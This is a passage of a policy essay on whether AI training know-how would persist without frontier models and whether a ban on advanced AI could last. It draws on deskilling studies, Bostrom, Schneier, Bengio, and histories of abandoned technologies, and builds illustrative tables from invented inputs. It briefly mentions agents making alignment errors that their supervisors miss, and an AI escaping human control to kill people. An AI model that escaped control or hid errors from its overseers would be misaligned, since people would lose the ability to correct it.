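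The agents also left a better record than most people do. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and another model rejected the paper if it omitted a detail needed to repeat the work. This immediately turned each discovery into explicit knowledge. At Los Alamos, by contrast, retired scientists had to explain decades-old measurements from memory.

Agents were further behind in March, when *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported that the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent when it tried to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own versions. Even then, agents could beat human engineers on narrow tasks with clear feedback. Many research decisions lack such feedback, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on these fuzzier tasks agents may make systematic errors that neither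 they nor their human supervisors notice. A group that relied on a model to teach it how to train frontier models would face the same danger, because beginners are the least able to tell good advice from bad.

### Finding the rules that experts leave out

Models might also preserve skill by inferring what experts know from records of their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with tutors who teach young children mathematics. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a mistake and turned the answers into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose.

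Cho and colleagues gave 320 short conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to extract the experts' way of thinking, and it produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and encouraging another attempt. They then had 456 people who had never tutored mathematics read different kinds of guidance and write replies to other mistakes. GPT-4o marked these replies out of ten for usefulness and care.

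| Guidance the novices received | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations | 0.48 lower |
| The three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 0.09 higher |

The novices with the last kind of guidance did significantly better than every other group, and about as well as the experts. The experts' replies therefore contained useful knowledge that their interviews had not conveyed, which in Collins's terms is relational knowledge. The missing knowledge was mostly about being kind. The experts had mentioned encouragement only as one of many options, whereas the model made it a definite step near the start.

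The result has several limits. When GPT-4o wrote replies itself, general teaching tips from two university websites helped it about as much overall as the method did, although the replies written with those tips were less useful for learning. Cho and colleagues relied on a model to mark the replies, but experienced tutors ranked a sample of them in a broadly similar order. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the method.

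The method can find only patterns that leave a trace in the records, so it would miss somatic knowledge, such as how a bond feels in a technician's hands, and much collective knowledge.

This method suits training models better than casting plutonium, because most of the work happens on computers and leaves code, messages and measurements behind. The method is harder to apply to the largest decisions, because there are few big training runs to learn from. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one to three conversations, the quality of its guidance was unstable.

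AI companies now have a practical reason to write down more of their know-how, since agents need instructions too. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's experience of training models into workflows and rules for an agent to follow. A person could read those instructions just as easily.

### When people stop practising

The same progress could weaken people's own skills. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours, where they helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. Those sessions probably also taught researchers how experienced colleagues find faults. If agents take over enough of these exchanges, more of the know-how will be held in model weights and the chips that run them.

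In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide models how this could happen across an economy. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's level of skill. Experts need novices for routine tasks that machines cannot do, and the best experts have more applicants than places.

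Suppose the ten best experts each employ ten novices, and automation cuts this to five each. Output rises at first, because machines do the routine work better and the fifty displaced novices can help other experts. But those fifty now learn from weaker teachers and later become weaker teachers. The best methods spread more slowly, even though every novice still has a job. Novices would pay to keep their places, but they have no money and can't borrow it, because a lender can't repossess a skill. So the experts have no reason to consider what later generations lose.

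Automation may instead increase the total number of novices trained, if it saves experts enough time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits a decline in training, because several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. However, these studies measure employment rather than skill. The leading AI companies are also still hiring newcomers. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, though nobody has published figures on how much those recruits learn to do without agents.

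In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the broken path from junior to expert the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their know-how into training data for the systems that replace them. This may be bad for the experts, but it also creates a backup of what they know.

Direct measurements of lost skill are scarce, and most come from other fields. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found such growths in about 28 per cent of examinations. After they got used to the AI, they found them in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so a heavier workload or different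 patients could explain some of the fall.

In a randomised experiment closer to AI work, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The experiment measured how much people learned in one sitting, so it is better evidence of missed training than of experts forgetting. But finding errors is a skill that a group would need if it had to train models without agents.

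Chip design know-how may be at greater risk of being lost than software know-how. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, describe how chip engineers have unwritten reasons for their choices, such as why a particular design can safely break a timing rule. Colleagues used to learn some of these reasons when they reviewed and fixed designs together. They argue that with AI agents doing that work, any knowledge not written down in a form AI can use will be lost. This is too strong, since engineers still talk to one another, and they offer no measurements. But they also point out that chip companies keep most designs confidential, so models have much less to learn from than they do in software. Models therefore do a poor job of preserving the craft that people would find hardest to rebuild.

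### If the strongest models disappeared

A group that relies on agents would slow down without them even if its members had forgotten nothing. Let *s* be the share of the work that agents do, measured by how long people used to take over it, and *k* how many times faster than people they do it. If people are out of practice and now take *m* times as long over that work as they once did, losing the agents makes the whole job take longer by this factor:

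**slowdown = [(1 − s) + s × m] / [(1 − s) + s / k]**

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, losing them makes the job take 1.8 times as long when people are still in practice (m = 1), and 2.7 times as long when people have become half as fast at the work the agents did (m = 2). If agents do nine-tenths of the work, the figures are 5.3 and 10. These inputs are invented, but they show why losing the models delays work much more as people hand over the last parts of the job. The formula assumes that people can still do every part, however slowly. If nobody could do one essential part, work would stop until someone relearned it.

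Whether people could still get help from AI depends on which models survive. Open-weight models could already teach and do a useful part of the work, and too many copies exist for anyone to erase them all. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the open-weight model Kimi K3, running in Anthropic's agent software Claude Code, trained a language model from scratch that was better than the one from the human recipe. Its result was slightly worse than the human recipe's when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Open-weight models did very badly at writing software to run a large model, but a group could use the free programs that already exist.

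Teaching also takes far less computing power than research. An ordinary computer running Kimi K3.1 Pro from a disk needs ten seconds to produce each fragment of text, so 10,000 fragments of reasoning about a failed training run would take a little over a day. That is far too slow for an agent that has to do thousands of experiments, but a team with nobody else to ask could tolerate it.

Manuals, open-weight models and several thousand experienced people all now preserve parts of the general craft. The position would be worse if only closed models held the skill, and they are clearly ahead. Opus 5.5 scored twice as high as the best open-weight model at choosing training data. Across all six tasks, open-weight agents averaged about half the human-built systems' score, while closed agents averaged slightly more than the human-built systems.

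The gap could grow if companies stopped publishing weights but kept improving their own models. Suppose that continued for fifteen years, while agents did nearly all the training work and few people learned to do it by hand. If a government then ordered the companies to delete their models, much of the working skill would be lost along with the products. People would still have the open-weight models and manuals of the 2020s, and many of those who trained models then would still be alive, though long out of practice. Models like those of the 2020s could probably be rebuilt fairly quickly. The methods agents had developed since then would be much harder to recover, unless the companies had kept the agents' code, notes and experiment records.

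## If AI know-how lasts, does it follow that AI cannot be stopped?

Most of today's AI know-how would probably survive for decades. Many people conclude from this that nobody can stop AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build advanced AI.
2. Anyone who has the knowledge can build it.
3. Sooner or later, someone who can build it will.
4. Attempts to hold AI back will therefore fail, or people will have to keep them up for ever.

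Lasting know-how alone does not make AI unstoppable. Nobody can realistically erase the published ideas, code and weights, though the skill of making advanced chips could fade within a generation. But to build something, people also need materials, money, colleagues and a reason to do it.

### Bostrom's conjecture and Schneier's conclusion

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which comes close to this argument. "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he conjectured, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He reasoned that neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny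 effort is enough.

Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A physically possible technology might be too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. A lasting ban on more advanced AI would have to achieve this second outcome.

The conjecture would still apply under a ban on AI alone, because physicists, statisticians and chip designers would keep working. By Bostrom's reasoning, their work would gradually make AI easier to build. But the conjecture gives no dates, and he presented it as a bold version of a plausible idea, not as an established result. He also noted that people can obtain a capability without using it.

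Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom called a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising", because people everywhere would have to stop inventing things, and the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he thought narrower limits could make sense, for example on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a small plant make bomb material. He thought slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth that risk, and that the world would probably be better off if enrichment somehow became harder. He did not conclude from his conjecture that restraint is pointless, because even if every possible technology will arrive, it matters when it arrives and whether protective technologies come first.

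The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (August 2026), comes much closer to that conclusion. He calls all attempts at control futile, including export controls, kill switches, limits on who may use a model, and pauses in research. He argues that most such rules apply in only one country, that most do not affect models people run on their own machines, and that any remaining American lead is only a few months. He wants policy to concentrate on defence. He says the US government should make clear that it will not ban models that are good at hacking, because defenders need the best ones. He also says newer models will attack software that older models wrote.

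These are strong reasons to doubt that a government could take back abilities that are already public. They are weaker for models nobody has trained yet, because training one takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make. Schneier also assumes that governments will not agree on global rules. He may be right, but that is a judgment about politics, and the lack of agreement would matter just as much if the knowledge were easy to erase.

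### From knowledge to ability

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, accepts that the genie is "possibly out of the bottle", because scientists may already have found most of the principles behind human-level AI. He still thinks regulation is worthwhile, because even reducing the probability of catastrophe would be a gain. He argues that a treaty can work only if governments have a common interest in it and can check each other's compliance. Software is easy to change and hide, so he suggests checking the chips. Governments could require advanced chips to run only code that a jointly chosen authority had approved.

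Bengio acknowledges that this could fail if researchers found ways to train AI with a tiny fraction of the compute. It would also fail if someone stole or published the weights of a dangerous model, because others could then run and adapt it cheaply. Either development would make it much easier for people with the know-how to obtain dangerous AI.

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that limits on training compute were already impossible to enforce, because volunteers could join their gaming computers over the internet and gamers had more computing power than AI developers. That comparison is out of date, since the world's gaming cards together probably have only about a tenth of the computing power of the AI chips sold so far.

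Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), worry mainly about cheaper training. They want governments to ban research into better AI methods as well as the training of more capable models. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, gives their reasons. A single paper in 2017 introduced a design that made it practical to train useful language models on specialised chips. If further breakthroughs let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments could prevent it only with much more intrusive measures, which would also fail sooner. Nobody could withdraw such a method after it was published.

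By a rough calculation, a ban that slowed research to a fifth of its pace could keep dangerous training out of ordinary homes for decades longer. A training run of 10^27 operations needs about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, or 6.5 million gaming cards a twentieth as fast. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then after about 15 years a single gaming card could do the job in 90 days. At a fifth of that pace, the wait would be about 75 years. Both waits would probably be longer, because the calculation ignores the card's small memory and the most important methods found so far have helped large runs much more than small ones.

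*If Anyone Builds It* admits that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better methods in private, and that some might share results in secret. It suggests that making publication illegal would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. That figure is a guess, but if it is right and one to two million people can train models, 1,000 to 2,000 of them would be willing to continue. They would have no grants, conferences or large data centres, so they would struggle to find methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs. But one discovery that worked on a small scale could spread to everyone else.

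### From ability to action

The claim that someone will build AI is more plausible when many groups can. Suppose each group able to build dangerous AI has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries that year is about 5 per cent with 5 such groups and over 99 per cent with 500. Keeping advanced chips scarce would limit the number of such groups, making an attempt less likely even if nobody's intentions changed.

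People also stop using many things that they still know how to make. Common Dreams makes this argument about nuclear weapons, distinguishing knowledge, which stays in libraries, from technology, which people keep only while they want it. One of its examples is the hand mortar, a gun from the 1600s for firing grenades. A soldier had to light a grenade, push it down the barrel, pick up the gun and aim, and the grenade could explode before he fired. Armies gave up the hand mortar, though nobody had banned it or forgotten how to make it. Cyclists likewise abandoned the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, and drivers abandoned the steam car.

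Abandoned bicycle and car designs are poor guides to AI. Cyclists moved to safer bicycles and drivers to petrol cars, so they gave up a device but kept the capability, and Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities. Common Dreams argues that nuclear weapons could also be abandoned because they are dangerous and almost useless. But more than a billion people use AI, and they are unlikely to lose interest in it unless something better replaces it.

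Morrison lists technologies that people gave up even though they worked. Leaded petrol improved engines but harmed people's nervous systems, and countries had phased it out for cars by 2021. In 2005, nine years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, 84 countries voted for a non-binding United Nations declaration against human cloning. The methods for cloning animals are public, yet no laboratory has shown that it produced a cloned child.

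These cases are closer to a ban on AI, but leaded petrol had good substitutes, and human cloning offered governments and companies little profit or power. Morrison's electric taxis support the other side, because they returned to London in 2019, after 122 years, when batteries were much better. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to come back in this way.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has searched for such cases more systematically and compiled a preliminary list of about 160 technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned. He cautioned that many needed much more investigation. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanical sawmills, because people wrongly believed Parliament had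 outlawed them. Governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and rarely hear about the ones nobody built. Once a technology has been abandoned, people also tend to assume it could never have worked.

His cases vary in strength. He counts Tokugawa Japan's control of guns as a 250-year ban, but later historians found that guns were common on farms. He says early American electric cars lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but petrol cars could also travel much further without a long stop. By his own account, some projects ended because they seemed unworkable or too expensive, and others because of political infighting. Treaties, public pressure or concern about risk were decisive in only a few cases. Because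 he lists only successes, his cases also cannot show how often attempts to stop a technology succeed.

Maas does not think AI resembles the technologies that were easier to restrain. Restraint seems to have been more likely when a project needed years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model, and several are competing.

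Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. Japan has tonnes of plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry, but no bomb. Still, nine countries do have nuclear weapons, so the claim that someone would build them was true. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers, at considerable risk. But if a single AI system could escape human control and kill people everywhere, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a ban that persuaded all but nine countries would not be enough.

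A lasting halt would therefore have to change what governments and companies want. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the same about nuclear weapons, and complained that policy had focused on controlling uranium and plutonium, perhaps because these are physical things. In their newspaper article, they called permanent disarmament ultimately a political problem, not a technical one. Brian Martin, an Australian scholar of science and technology, agreed that interests matter but thought the two had ignored the people who knew most about changing those interests. MacKenzie and Spinardi had apparently consulted nobody from the peace movement, which had never accepted that the bomb was permanent.

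Beliefs about what is inevitable also affect what people do. Martin describes one of MacKenzie's examples, the belief that computers would keep getting faster at a regular rate. Companies treated that rate as a goal and met it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". A government that is certain its rival will build advanced AI has a strong reason to build it first, and if the rival reasons the same way, both build it.

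### How long a restart would take

If people did have to guard against a restart for ever, how hard that was would depend on the reconstitution time. Schell and Ford's disagreement about nuclear rearmament was also essentially about how long rebuilding would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi could imagine good intelligence agencies detecting an attempt to rebuild nuclear arsenals before it succeeded, provided countries had open skies and open borders, and especially if the project had to produce new uranium or plutonium.

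Suppose that those keeping watch have a chance *p* of discovering a secret project in any given month. The chance that it stays hidden for the *T* months it needs is:

**chance of staying hidden = (1 − p)^T**

The table applies this to rough times based on the evidence about each layer of AI capability.

| What the group has to do | Time needed | Stays hidden if *p* is 2% | Stays hidden if *p* is 10% |
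|---|---|---|---|
| Download a published model and run it | About a day | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Train a model with chips, code and experienced staff | 3 months | 94% | 73% |
| Relearn frontier training, with chips and code | 18 months | 70% | 15% |
| Rebuild an advanced chip factory, with suppliers still working | 4½ years | 34% | 0.3% |
| Rebuild the suppliers as well | 10 years | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

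Both values of *p* are invented. A project that has stayed hidden for five years is probably harder to find than most, but longer projects tend to be more visible. A chip factory needs a large site, a lot of power and water, and hundreds of specialised machines, whereas someone with a model on a hard drive needs none of these. The longest times would apply only if governments had also collected nearly all the existing chips, as Krueger's plan requires.

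Governments can discover a project and still fail to stop it. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence knew about South Africa's small secret weapons programme and could monitor it in reasonable detail. South Africa still built its bombs. A long reconstitution time gives governments time to agree on a response, but they still have to be willing to act.

Ritchie thinks nobody can guarantee that disarmament will last, and that requiring a guarantee makes disarmament seem impossible. He distinguishes "total irreversibility", which is unattainable, from "adequate irreversibility", which means making a return harder. An earlier study that he cites ranks measures by how costly and difficult they would make rearmament, from taking warheads apart but keeping the components, at the weak end, to giving up the means of production, at the strong end. For AI, deleting a model while its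 developers keep their chips and staff would be near the weak end.

Common Dreams repeats Bertrand Russell's comparison of nuclear deterrence to walking a tightrope, where a person might stay up for five or even fifteen minutes, but not for a hundred years. The same objection applies to a permanent ban on AI if the chance of failure stays the same each year, but it is much weaker if that chance falls. The next table starts with a 2 per cent chance that the ban fails in its first year.

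| How the yearly chance of failure changes | Ban still in force after 30 years | Ban still in force after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% each year | 73% | 67% |
| Stays at 2% | 55% | 13% |
| Rises by 5% each year | 26% | Almost 0% |

These inputs are also invented. If the chance of failure falls over time, the ban has about a two-in-three chance of lasting indefinitely, because the later years add almost no risk. The chance of failure might fall as experienced people retired, chips wore out and companies found other ways to make money. It would rise if researchers kept finding cheaper methods, or if other industries made ordinary chips much faster. A ban could therefore last even if the knowledge survived, as long as restarting kept getting harder or fewer people wanted to do it.

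### What deliberate forgetting would cost

A permanent halt would give up whatever good more advanced AI might do. Bengio responds that finding a cure for cancer a bit later would be worthwhile if the delay avoided a disaster. This argument supports a delay, but under a permanent ban the cure might never come. Maas points out that people who worry about the distant future have generally wanted humanity to develop safe AI eventually, partly because it might help to prevent other catastrophes. He thinks they might still prefer to give up some kinds of AI permanently if making them safe seemed extremely unlikely.

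Enforcement would also require governments to watch researchers. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, because other people could rediscover the information. When the necessary equipment is widespread, he thinks the general solution involves surveillance and extremely effective policing. He acknowledges that such powers could have very serious downsides but barely discusses them in his paper. If Anyone Builds It calls for police and intelligence agencies to track down underground research networks. Krueger's plan might extend monitoring to former chip workers.

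Howard cites a warning from Yo Shavit, who has studied how governments could use chips to verify compliance with rules on AI training. Enforcing such rules on every chip would mean policing what people do on their own computers, which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable. Rules that covered only large data centres would avoid this, but they would work only while dangerous training needed a data centre. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to want slower research into cheaper training, although banning that research would itself require some surveillance.

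Howard's main concern is that controls would concentrate power. The licences he discussed would give a few companies full access to the strongest models and everyone else a restricted service. He warned that those with full access could become more powerful than any state, and that others would try to steal the models. A ban that applied to everyone would avoid that inequality, but the governments enforcing it would be tempted to exempt their own military laboratories, and secrecy would make such exemptions hard to discover.

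Secrecy would also make it harder to defend against the models already in circulation. People who found weaknesses in those models, or ways to make them safer, could no longer publish freely if their work might also help someone build better models. Schneier already objects that the limits American companies put on their models' hacking abilities hinder security research while attackers use other models. A research ban could exempt defensive work, but officials would then have to decide which papers were safe to publish.

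Inspectors would also need to understand frontier training, or they might not recognise a secret run. To stay in practice, they would have to train models themselves or work closely with people who did. If everyone else forgot how, the inspectors would be among the last people able to restart frontier AI.
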